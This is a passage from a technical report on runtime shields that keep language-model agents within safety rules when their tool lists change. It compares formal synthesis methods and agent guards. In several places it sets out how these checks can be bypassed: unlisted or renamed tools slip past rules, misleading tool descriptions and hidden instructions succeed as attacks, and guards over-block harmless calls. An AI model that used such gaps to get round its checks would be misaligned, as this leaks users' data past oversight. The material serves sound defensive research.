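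3. A GR(1) solver checks whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees. If not, the learning program weakens some of those too.
4. The solver computes a new shield.

In one test, a pump in a mine had to run when the water was high but stay off when there was methane, which could explode. The original rules assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, no action satisfied both rules. The system changed the first rule so that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. Agents with the updated shield then met the repaired rules in every evaluation, whereas agents with a fixed shield that had enforced both original rules failed in every one.

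Solving GR(1) games is fairly fast, but Georgescu and colleagues warn that the loop of learning and checking can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A monitor can warn that a recurring event is overdue, but it can't prove that the event has stopped for good, since it might still happen later.

When tools change, the main risk is that the repair drops the wrong rule. If `revoke_link` disappears while a link is open, a repair program could restore a solution by dropping Rule 2, which would let the agent finish with the link open. The new proof would be correct, but it would cover a weaker guarantee than the company intended. The operator should therefore decide before deployment which rules a program may weaken and which need a person's approval.

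A specification can sometimes be repaired without weakening its guarantees. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, give the example of a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. The original rules assumed that nobody would ever lock the connection. When somebody did, an earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. Assuming instead that every lock eventually ends is enough to keep all the original guarantees. Their program searches for several repairs and ranks them, and in five case studies it found repairs that kept every guarantee.

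The office could similarly assume only that `revoke_link` never fails twice in a row, rather than that it always works. The agent could then safely share a link with four calls left, enough for a second attempt at revoking it. But a single failure can't show that the next attempt will succeed, so the guarantee would depend on a guess that fits the evidence so far.

### How often would this happen?

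Bharti measured an 11.9% chance that a server's registry entry changes within 30 days. If an agent uses 20 servers and each has this chance, an average of 2.4 will change each month. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one server changes is 1 − 0.881²⁰, or about 92%. Counting only changed descriptions, the rate is 3.3% per server, which gives an average of 0.7 servers a month and about a 49% chance of at least one change.

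These figures are only a rough guide to how often re-synthesis would be needed, because registry entries don't list tools and a few busy servers account for most of the changes. Many changes also need no new shield. A reworded description may leave the tool itself unchanged, and a new tool can stay blocked until someone wants to use it.

The estimate is still good enough to compare engineers' time with computing time. If 2.4 changes a month each need a new shield, and engineers spend two hours formalising and reviewing each one, their work takes almost five hours a month. Solving the game with 126,976 transitions 2.4 times takes about 0.3 seconds in total, at the assumed speed. The two hours are a guess, but even at one minute each, the engineers' work would take far longer than the computation.

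Solving the game becomes slow for large models. With 30 tools and two outcomes per call, it takes more than two hours once the agent has 27 facts, and with unrestricted temporal logic it could take that long with far fewer. For smaller models, a faster solver would save the operator little time, and the best way to reduce the work is to have fewer tools to formalise. Engineers can review new tools in weekly batches because the old shield blocks them in the meantime, but removed and altered tools can't wait that long.

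## Can a shield be replaced in the middle of a task?

A new shield can take over in the middle of a task if it can still enforce the rules from the run's current state and starts with an accurate record of what has already happened. Proving the new shield correct doesn't establish either condition, because the proof covers only runs that start inside the new shield's winning region.

Suppose the office agent has read a private file and shared a link. It has four calls left when the server removes `revoke_link`. The operator has already prepared a shield for this case, but the shield's winning region contains no position with an open link, so it blocks every call and the agent can't continue.

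It is worse if the software starts the new shield in its usual initial state, with nothing read and no link open. The shield then allows both `send_external` and `done`, so the agent can leak the file and finish with the link open, even though every decision the shield makes is correct given its records.

Engineers can cause the same problem by simplifying the model. If the server removes `share_link` as well, no remaining tool affects links, and an engineer might delete the fact "link open" to make the game smaller. New runs would be safe, but a run that already had an open link could finish without closing it.

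Copying the old facts across prevents these errors, but the old shield may never have recorded a fact that the new one needs. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes*, give an example from a cancer ward. A new regulation forbids doctors to prescribe medicine while a patient has unexamined test results. The old workflow didn't track whether results had arrived. If the new workflow started by assuming that no results were waiting, a doctor could prescribe without seeing results that had already arrived, so the researchers require staff to examine any results first.

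The office equivalent is a new rule that forbids `send_external` after the agent has seen untrusted text. Unless the operator can check the run's history, the new shield should start by assuming that the agent has already seen some. A new fact can safely start as false only if nothing before the switch could have made it true. For example, no access could have been outstanding before `grant_access` existed.

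### Carrying obligations over

Live synthesis computes a system that takes over from one that is already running. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) gives the example of a satellite that collects data from base stations on Mars and sends them instructions. If one station breaks down, engineers have to update the satellite's program, which would otherwise wait forever for that station. But restarting it with new rules could leave another station waiting for an instruction that the old program still had to send.

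Finkbeiner and colleagues extend linear temporal logic to a language called LiveLTL to describe a correct handover. A specification has separate rules for the old and new systems, and its meaning also depends on the old system's history up to the switch. The new system must satisfy its own rules from the switch onwards and meet every obligation the old rules had already created. The old rules create no further obligations after the switch.

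Take an office agent with this old rule, which requires every open link to be closed eventually:

G(`link_open` → F ¬`link_open`)

Before the switch, the agent calls `read_private`, `share_link` and `read_private`. LiveLTL applies the G only to these three steps. No link is open after the first call, so that step creates no obligation. A link is open after the second and third calls, and both steps leave the same obligation, F ¬`link_open`. If ψ stands for the new rules, the new system must satisfy:

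**ψ ∧ F ¬`link_open`**

If the server has renamed `revoke_link` to `unshare` and the engineers have modelled the new name, the agent can meet this obligation. If no tool closes links any more, the solver reports that no correct update exists.

LiveLTL carries over duties but not prohibitions. It ends every G in the old rules at the switch, including the second G in Rule 1, G(`read_private` → G ¬`send_external`). The new rules apply only to what happens after the switch. So even if both sets contain Rule 1, an agent could read a private file before the switch and send it out afterwards without breaking either set. Engineers can prevent this by writing the new rule about a stored fact, as in G(`private_data_read` → ¬`send_external`), and copying that fact over at the switch.

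Engineers can compute an update for one known history or for every history the old system could have produced. In both cases, the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the old and new rules, the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis for linear temporal logic. The proof for the second case reduces the problem to a single game in which the environment makes the old system's moves and chooses when to switch. The new system may therefore have to take over any obligation the old system might have had.

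Finkbeiner and colleagues tested 21 updates. Nine changed a robot's task, for instance from visiting places in sequence to patrolling them, and all nine worked after any history. The other twelve were mostly based on problems from a synthesis competition. Eight of them worked after any history, and four worked only after some histories. Covering every history added little time, with the slowest case rising from 16.3 seconds to 17.2.

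One failure involved an arbiter, a program that gives clients access to a shared resource only when they request it. Adding a third client worked in 6 of the 11 situations that the old arbiter could leave behind. In the other 5, the old rules required the new arbiter to grant access that a client had already requested, but the new rules forbade this because the request had come before the new arbiter started. An office shield would have the same problem if it allowed `revoke_link` only after a `share_link` call made since the shield started.

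### Choosing the moment to switch

In LiveLTL the switch happens at a given moment, and the new system has to cope with whatever it inherits. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) instead computes a controller that manages the transition and can wait for a suitable moment. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, apply this approach to drones. Their method uses four events:

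- `hotSwap`: the new controller replaces the old one but may continue to follow the old rules.
- `stopOld`: the old rules stop applying.
- `reconfig`: the available equipment or software changes.
- `startNew`: the new rules start to apply.

After `hotSwap`, the other three events must all happen eventually. The user can write a transition requirement to restrict their order and what happens between them. The table compares several transition requirements from the hospital and drone studies.

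| Transition requirement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hospital | A nurse may give medicine without a signed prescription after the old rules end and before the new ones start |
| The old or the new rules apply at every moment | A drone's old patrol area becomes a no-fly zone, and its old no-fly zone becomes the patrol area | No solution |
| Only certain behaviour is allowed between the two sets of rules | The same drone must stay in two given grid cells | The drone can switch |
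| A particular step must happen between the two sets of rules | Hospital staff must examine any new test results and do nothing else | The hospital can switch from any state |
| The old rules must stay in force in certain states | A nurse has reported distrust of a patient's record, and nobody has given the medicine yet | The hospital delays the switch |

The controller can wait before adopting new rules. For example, a delivery drone has two packages on board when new rules forbid carrying three at once. Under the new delivery plan, it would have to pick up a third at its next stop. The controller therefore follows the old plan until the drone has dropped off both packages, then adopts the new rules.

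Zudaire and colleagues also explain that one controller must handle every state the old one could be in, because the drone keeps flying while a laptop on the ground computes the update, and nobody knows where it will be when the computation finishes. Covering every state makes the controller large. In the hospital example, the old controller has 188 states and the new one has 2,291, while the controllers that manage the transition have between 9,817 and 18,667.

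Zudaire and colleagues' method by default drops the old mission's unfinished liveness obligations at the switch, whereas LiveLTL keeps them. Dropping them is useful if a drone has to abandon a delivery, but would be dangerous for an agent with an open link. The office's operator could add the transition requirement G(`stopOld` → ¬`link_open`), which keeps the old rules in force until the agent has closed every link.

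This works only if `revoke_link` is still available. In the drone system, the controller gives the `reconfig` command, so it can finish using the old equipment first. But the owner of an MCP server can remove a tool without waiting for an agent to finish using it. If engineers treat permanent removal as something the environment may do at any moment, the shield never allows `share_link`, just as when revocation can always fail. Dynamic controller update therefore suits changes that the operator schedules, such as an upgrade of the company's own server.

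### Adapting with strategies prepared in advance

If a tool is only unavailable for a while, an agent may be able to adapt without a new shield. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room, assuming that every door keeps opening. An ordinary GR(1) strategy may give up on all the rooms if one door stays shut, because the broken assumption makes the whole "if … then" formula true. The adaptive strategy starts by assuming that every door will keep opening, and works as follows:

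1. Before deployment, a program computes a strategy for each possible set of working doors. Each strategy covers as many rooms as possible and never prevents a door from opening.
2. During the run, every door has a score, which returns to 1 whenever the door opens. While the door is shut, the score falls by a certain percentage at each step. This percentage shrinks every time the door opens.
3. The software uses the scores to estimate how likely each set of doors is, and picks a strategy at random with these probabilities.

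With the settings used in the tests, a door that has opened once and then stays shut for three steps has a score of 0.17. After ten openings, the same three steps lower the score only to 0.56, so a short interruption matters less once a door has proved reliable.

Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot eventually settles on the best strategy with probability one. The proof assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't affect which doors keep opening, and that there is a limit to how long those doors stay shut. In 12 test games, the software took between 72 and 274 steps on average before it gave the right strategy a lasting probability above 99%.

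This method could help a long-running office agent that uses two link services. If one stopped responding, the agent would gradually rely on the other without anyone computing a new shield. But an agent limited to six calls would finish long before the method settled. The number of strategies also doubles with each assumption, so 20 services with one assumption each would require more than a million strategies.

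The method doesn't handle new or altered tools, because all the strategies are computed for the same game. A malicious server also violates the method's assumptions if it waits until the agent has opened a link and then stops closing links.

### Four options for a running task

When tools change during a task, the operator has four options, each with its own test: let the run finish under the old shield, freeze the tools, switch to a new shield, or hand the task to a person.

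| Option | Test |
|---|---|
| Finish under the old shield | In every position the run can still reach, the old shield allows at least one action that still exists, and every outcome of the allowed actions stays in the old winning region |
| Freeze the tools for the task | The operator controls the code and services behind every tool the run may use, and can keep them unchanged until it ends |
| Switch to the new shield | The run's current position, translated into the new model, lies in the new winning region |
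| Hand over to a person | None of the other tests passes, or the software can't carry them out |

**Finishing under the old shield** is the simplest choice when a server adds a tool, because the old shield can block the new tool. After `revoke_link` is removed, the test usually fails, even if no link is open, because the old shield might still let the agent share a link. The test passes if no link is open and at most two calls are left, because the old shield no longer allows `share_link` by then.

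**Freezing the tools** means that tasks in progress keep the old versions while new tasks get the new ones. Nahabedian and colleagues call this a delayed change. A company can do it on its own servers by running both versions for a while. But tasks in progress also keep any security flaw that the new version fixes, which matters more for an agent that runs for months than for one that makes six calls.

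Freezing only the client's copy of the tool list isn't enough, because the server can still change the tools. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also removed sessions, so successive calls from one task may reach different copies of a server, and these may run different versions during a gradual upgrade. According to the protocol's list of changes, servers that need to remember something between calls should issue a "handle", which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. A server could use this handle to keep a task on one version, but an operator can't assume that it does.

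**Switching to the new shield** is safest in positions that are winning under both shields. In the office, these are the 12 positions with no open link. From there, the new shield can take over immediately, or the old one can keep the run safe until the switch, as long as the old tools still work. If the server's owner announces the removal of `revoke_link` in advance, the agent can get from any of the old shield's ten other winning positions to one of these 12 by calling `revoke_link` once.

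Krishna and colleagues prove a similar result for goals that must recur forever. An agent can follow any strategy for a while and then switch to a winning one, provided its position is in the winning region when it switches. For Rules 1 and 2, the new position must also include the facts about private data and open links.

**Handing over to a person** is the only option if a link is open and no tool can close it. The shield should block further calls and list the open links for the person. Once the person has closed them, the run is back in the new winning region and can continue under the new shield. The links stay open in the meantime, so the operator needs someone who can respond quickly.

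### The gap before the client notices

A client can't apply any of these tests until it detects the change. Its cached tool list can be wrong before its freshness time expires, because a change on the server doesn't shorten that time.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the client in the official Python kit reuses a fresh list without contacting the server and never updates it in the background. The client limits every freshness time to 24 hours, so without a change notice a list could be almost a day out of date. Even if the client has subscribed to notices, a request made just as one arrives may get the old list once more.

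The client can also force a new fetch of the tool list, and an operator could require one before every `share_link` call. This confirms that `revoke_link` exists at that moment, but the agent needs it to exist several calls later. Fetching more often shortens the time a change can go unnoticed, but a server can still change a tool immediately after sending the list.

Errors can reveal a change sooner. McCaffrey allows clients to fetch the tool list early if a call fails because the tool doesn't exist or its arguments are invalid. A shield should do this whenever `revoke_link` fails unexpectedly. But if the altered tool still accepts the old arguments, there may be no error.

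Calls that have been sent but not yet answered are harder to handle. Suppose the client has sent `share_link` and learns that `revoke_link` is gone before it receives an answer. Cancelling the call may not stop it. Under Model Context Protocol's draft specification, a server may ignore a cancellation if it has already finished the call or can't cancel it, and the client should ignore any answer that arrives after it cancels. In the official Ruby kit, according to Model Context Protocol, cancelling doesn't forcibly stop a tool that is already running. The shield must therefore assume that the link may be open, even if the client has cancelled the call.

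To switch shields safely, the software should:

1. Stop sending new calls.
2. Wait for outstanding calls to finish, up to a time limit.
3. Copy the old facts, and list every position the run could be in if a call's result or a new fact is uncertain.
4. Check that all these positions lie in the new winning region.
5. Start the new shield if they do, and otherwise alert a person.

*Morpheus* (2015), a system for updating the programs that control computer networks, follows a similar procedure. It waits for the old program to become idle, then uses a function to convert that program's stored state for the new one. With a firewall, this lets existing connections continue while the new rules apply to new connections.

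One logical call can also consist of two requests. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, the server requests it under Model Context Protocol (2026), and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. A user might take an hour to answer, and the tool could change in that time, so the shield should check the repeated call as a new one, using a newly fetched tool list.

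## How do current shields for language-model agents treat a changed tool list?

Some current shields for language-model agents block a tool that appears after deployment, while others probably let the agent call it without checking any rule. Most of their developers don't discuss this case, so these claims are largely inferences from how each system works. MENTOR comes closest to classical shield synthesis.

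### How MENTOR builds its shield

MENTOR starts from a procedural manual, which is a set of written instructions for a job such as booking business trips. Anand and colleagues use a manual with three rules:

- The agent must check the distance before it books anything.
- It may not book flights for distances below 500 km.
- Business class requires an urgent reason and the absence of an economy seat.

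Before deployment, three language models and some ordinary software turn the manual into a shield:

1. One model translates the manual and the tool schema into temporal-logic formulas and constraints on arguments.
2. Another model writes test runs based on the manual and labels each one as compliant or not.
3. A program applies the formulas to the test runs and lists the disagreements. The translator corrects its formulas or disputes the label, and a third model settles whatever remains.
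4. Software converts the formulas into a game and computes a strategy template that marks unsafe and progressing calls.

If the formulas and the labels agree in the end, that is some evidence that the formulas are right, but not proof, because both come from language models that read the same manual.

Suppose the agent must book a trip from Toronto to Chicago, and the user asks for business class without giving an urgent reason. The agent first tries to book a train. The shield blocks this and suggests `check_distance`, which returns 700 km, so flying is permitted. The agent then tries to book business class, and the shield suggests the same flight in economy. The shield also blocks `done` until a booking has succeeded.

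Tools often return free text, so another language model, the labeler, converts each reply into one of a few fixed labels, such as "500 km or more". The shield's decisions follow mechanically from these labels, but a wrong label can cause a wrong decision. In one domain, an agent using the model Qwen3 had an 80% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs when GPT-4.1 did the labeling. With any of five open-weight labelers, the chance was at most 7%. With a small model fine-tuned for labeling, it was 68%.

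MENTOR can deliver its decisions through a prompt shield or a token shield. The prompt shield returns a written refusal with a suggested call. The token shield changes the model's next-word probabilities so that the model can't write the name of a tool that is unsafe at that point and is more likely to write the name of a useful one.

### What the tests found

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards: AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard. *AgentSpec: Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing safety rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges calls directly.

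The table gives results for four domains of the MANTRA benchmark. Each figure is the share of successful runs, averaged over four open-weight agents.

| Guard | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
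| MENTOR, token shield | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

The better version of MENTOR scored highest in 14 of the 16 combinations of agent and domain. The exceptions were Operations and Retail with Qwen3.6, where AgentSpec was slightly ahead. The AgentSpec rules for this test came from MENTOR's translation process, so AgentSpec wasn't disadvantaged by a weaker translation of the manual.

The prompt shield also made a small model competitive with larger commercial ones. In Operations, it raised Gemma 4's success rate from 63% to 84% of runs, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 72% and 76% without a shield.

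A run could fail because the agent broke a rule or because it never finished the task, so these scores don't show how many violations each guard prevented. A guard that only blocks calls can prevent a violation but leave the task unfinished, and so score no better than using no guard.

This happened often. In one task, the user asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't permit. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated every call as needing the user's confirmation.

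A prompt shield's suggestions help only if the agent follows them. In one task, Llama 3.1, a small model, had to check an inventory before giving a patient food. Under the prompt shield, it ignored the suggestions, repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. Under the token shield, it checked the inventory and completed the task.

The main cost comes before deployment. Anand and colleagues used a Claude subscription costing $100 a month for the translation, and labelling with GPT-4.1 cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per MANTRA task. The translation needs a strong model. When Claude Sonnet rather than Claude Opus 5 wrote the Operations rules, Llama 3.1's chance of succeeding on all three attempts fell from 38% to 9%. At least part of this work must be repeated when the tool schema changes.

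### A tool that MENTOR's rules don't mention

Anand and colleagues don't say what happens when a tool appears after the shield has been built. Their definitions determine what happens in a closely related case, where the tool was in the schema from the start but no rule mentions it.

MENTOR's formulas consist of propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as "this call books a flight". After each call, the shield records the propositions that the call made true. If there are none, it records an empty set and continues.

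Suppose the office agent's schema includes `upload_file`, but no proposition refers to it. A call to it adds an empty set to the record. Rule 1 bans only `send_external`, so the formula still holds, and any open duty stays open. No argument constraint applies either, because each one is attached to a proposition. The shield should therefore classify the call as safe but not progressing, and let it through even after the agent has read private data. (A formula about what must happen at the very next step could still block it.)

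A classical shield has no basis for allowing a call to a tool that its rules don't mention, but MENTOR effectively treats such a tool as irrelevant to the rules. This is convenient for manuals, since many lookup tools need no rule, but an omission by the translator can go unnoticed.

Depending on the software, a call to a tool added later might be rejected as invalid or treated like any other call that makes no proposition true. A default-deny rule would ensure that the call is rejected.

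If `revoke_link` is removed while a link is open, the shield will presumably refuse `done` and keep recommending a call that the server rejects. But MENTOR stops refusing `done` after a preset number of calls (25 in the MANTRA tests), so the agent could then finish with the link open and break Rule 2.

A redefined tool can also disable a rule in a way that is harder to notice. MENTOR treats a missing field in a tool's reply as an empty value. If a rule reads the field `confidential` to decide whether a file is private, and the server renames that field, the proposition "private data read" might never become true, and the ban on outside messages would then never take effect.

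### Five other systems

The remaining systems vary widely in design. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules from policy documents and attaches them to types of action. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) builds a verified inventory of an agent's tools and limits which ones the agent can use at each step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) adds ordinary program checks to known tools.

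In the table, the entries for unlisted tools are inferences from each system's definitions, except for Progent, whose developers state the rule.

| System | What its rules refer to | When someone produces them | A call to an unlisted tool | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | Events, such as a call to a named tool, plus conditions | Before the run, by hand or with a language model | Runs, unless a rule covers every action | Unsafe actions stopped, delay |
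| Progent, Shi and colleagues | Tool names and arguments | At the start of each task, with updates during it | Blocked, unless an update adds it | Successful attacks, tasks completed |
| ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues | Types of action and facts about the situation | Before deployment, from policy documents | Depends on a threshold | Accuracy in recognising unsafe runs, false alarms |
| AgenTRIM, Betser and colleagues | Tools with a low-risk or high-risk label | Before deployment, with a judge at runtime | Blocked | Tools found, successful attacks, tasks completed |
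| Symbolic guardrails, Hong and colleagues | Mostly the arguments of known tools | Before deployment, by programmers | Runs unchecked, unless the software enforces a fixed schema | Violations without guardrails, tasks completed |

An **AgentSpec** rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a call to `Transfer` can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and can respond by asking the user. A tool with a new name doesn't trigger this rule. Developers can also write a default-deny rule with a general trigger that fires before every action.

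With hand-written rules, AgentSpec caught more than 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. It also stopped every hazardous action in a set of simulated household tasks, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took less than three milliseconds on average.

Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples caught 87% of the risky code. Some failures occurred because the rules followed the examples too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting critical configuration files might protect only the files named in the examples. Newly added tools are likely to cause the same problem, since the examples didn't include them.

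In Progent, a language model writes a list of permitted calls for the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver checks whether the new list permits any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval, as 6% of updates did in one test. Otherwise, the change takes effect immediately.

The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, but the effects of a permitted call can still change. If a server changes `share_link` so that it exposes a document's earlier drafts, the set of permitted calls stays the same and the solver reports nothing.

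Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools. In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. An operator who did the same with a changing tool list could admit a new tool without anyone reviewing it.

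Progent's rules also can't refer to earlier calls, so a fixed set of them can't express Rule 1. Once the agent had read private data, the language model would have to update the rules to ban `send_external`. In the Operations tests, Anand and colleagues found that such updates rarely captured dependence on earlier calls.

ShieldAgent gives each type of action its own group of weighted rules. It calculates the probability of the situation with and without the action, and allows the action if the first minus the second is at least a threshold ε. If an action has no rules, the difference is zero. Assuming the software treats a missing group as empty, it allows the action when ε is zero or negative and blocks it when ε is positive. An operator who sets ε to reduce false alarms may not realise that it also determines whether unlisted tools are allowed.

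In AgenTRIM, Betser and colleagues point out that most defences against hidden instructions assume a fixed and correct list of tools, although MCP servers change theirs. Their program first reads the agent's code to find its tools. It then runs the agent with requests designed to trigger each tool, and checks the records to confirm that the tool exists and what it does. In tests on 500 agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools, this process missed 0.3% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist.

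At runtime, AgenTRIM lets the agent use either all the low-risk tools or only the high-risk ones the agent has just proposed. It blocks any tool in neither group. If the operator reran the inventory step after each change, it could save engineers some of the work of admitting new tools, but Betser and colleagues describe it as a step before deployment.

Hong and colleagues examined 126 safety and security requirements from three benchmarks and judged that symbolic guardrails, which use ordinary program logic, could enforce 93 of them (74%). Only five of these 93 needed temporal logic or data-flow tracking. Most needed a single check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it.

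This simplifies maintenance, because a check on one tool stays valid when a server adds another. It also suggests that many agents need full synthesis for only a few of their rules. But the benchmarks come from agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none that stated checkable rules that applied across tasks. The best evidence for single-tool checks therefore comes from agents whose tools probably change least.

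Without guardrails, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Hong and colleagues report no violations with guardrails, but the design guarantees this because the same checks both defined and blocked violations. The more informative result is that blocking didn't reduce the share of tasks completed. On a benchmark for in-car assistants, the share rose from 59% to 72%, possibly because the error messages helped the agent try something else.

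### Could a language model judge new tools instead?

A language model that judges each call doesn't need a list of tools. It can read the definition of `post_webhook`, recognise that the tool sends data to another company, and block the call if the agent has already read private data, without anyone updating a rule. It can also apply rules that are hard to formalise, such as Hong and colleagues' example of an airline agent that may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The model can recognise such a request even when it is phrased in a way that a program checking for the word "compensation" would miss.

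The published results for judges are mixed. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a policy and the record of a web agent's run, and asked whether the run was safe. GPT-4o was right in 73% to 76% of cases, depending on the type of attack. Asking about each rule separately raised accuracy to about 82%, but raised the false-alarm rate from about 7% to 15–18%. ShieldAgent, which uses language models to establish the facts and then applies explicit rules, was right in about 91% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

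Judges can also be inconsistent. In the business-class task, DynaGuard blocked the initial request in 12 runs and allowed it in two. In a software-installation task, it judged one run correctly, but in another it kept blocking `done` because it missed that the agent had already archived a required report.

These figures probably understate what a judge could do now, because neither comparison used a current leading model as the judge. GPT-4o is old and DynaGuard is specialised. Newer models also break fewer rules as agents. On one of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5.

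Even a judge that reads perfectly could approve a leak if a new tool's description is false. Shi and colleagues thought that people would also struggle to recognise the look-alike tools in ASB without knowing which ones to trust. Using a judge instead of a list of tools still requires evidence about those tools.

A judge is more useful as an addition to a shield than as a replacement. If it can only refuse calls that the shield would allow, its mistakes can't cause a leak that the shield would have prevented. But it could make the agent break Rule 2 by refusing `revoke_link` when two calls are left and a link is open. The operator should therefore ignore the judge whenever the shield allows only one action.

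### An experiment that would test a changing tool list

The results above come from tests with fixed tool lists, so they don't show what happens when the list changes while a shield is running. MCPEvol-Bench changed the tools, but it measured how well agents completed tasks and had no shield.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) mentions three related evaluations. GrantBox measures how often agents misuse their permissions under attack, Ajar measures how much permission a defence leaves open, and AuthBench tests whether models can write a minimal set of permissions for a task. It would be useful to repeat Ajar's measurement after a server adds a tool.

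The missing experiment looks feasible. Shi and colleagues have already moved AgentDojo's tools and tasks to MCP servers, so researchers could change the tools by editing a server. They would need to add rules with obligations, such as closing links before finishing, and then make one of six changes:

- Add a harmless tool.
- Add a tool that can leak data, with an honest description.
- Add the same tool with a misleading description.
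- Remove the only tool that can meet an obligation.
- Rename that tool.
- Change its behaviour but keep its definition.

Each change could happen before the run or while an obligation is open. Researchers could compare five setups: no shield, an old shield that ignores unknown tools, the same shield with default-deny, a recomputed shield, and a current leading model as a judge. That gives 60 combinations. If a combination had no violations in 100 runs, its true violation rate would probably be below about 3%.

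Hong and colleagues paid about $80 to run a benchmark of 50 to 300 tasks once, or between $0.27 and $1.60 per task. At those prices, the experiment's 6,000 runs would cost between $1,600 and $9,600.

The researchers should count violations by checking which messages were sent and which links are still open. The shield's own records would not show that a tool's behaviour had changed, and a poorly designed scoring program can miss even more. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer for one benchmark, SOP-Bench, did not check the arguments of calls. In 68% of the patient-registration runs scored as successful, unshielded Qwen3 had registered a patient with details that didn't match its own lookups.

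An evaluation that counts only violations would favour a shield that blocks everything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for systems that limit agents' permissions, and recommends also measuring wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and delay. When the tool list changes, researchers should also record how often the agent tries to call the new tool, because a run without violations doesn't test how the shield handles that tool if the agent never tries to call it.
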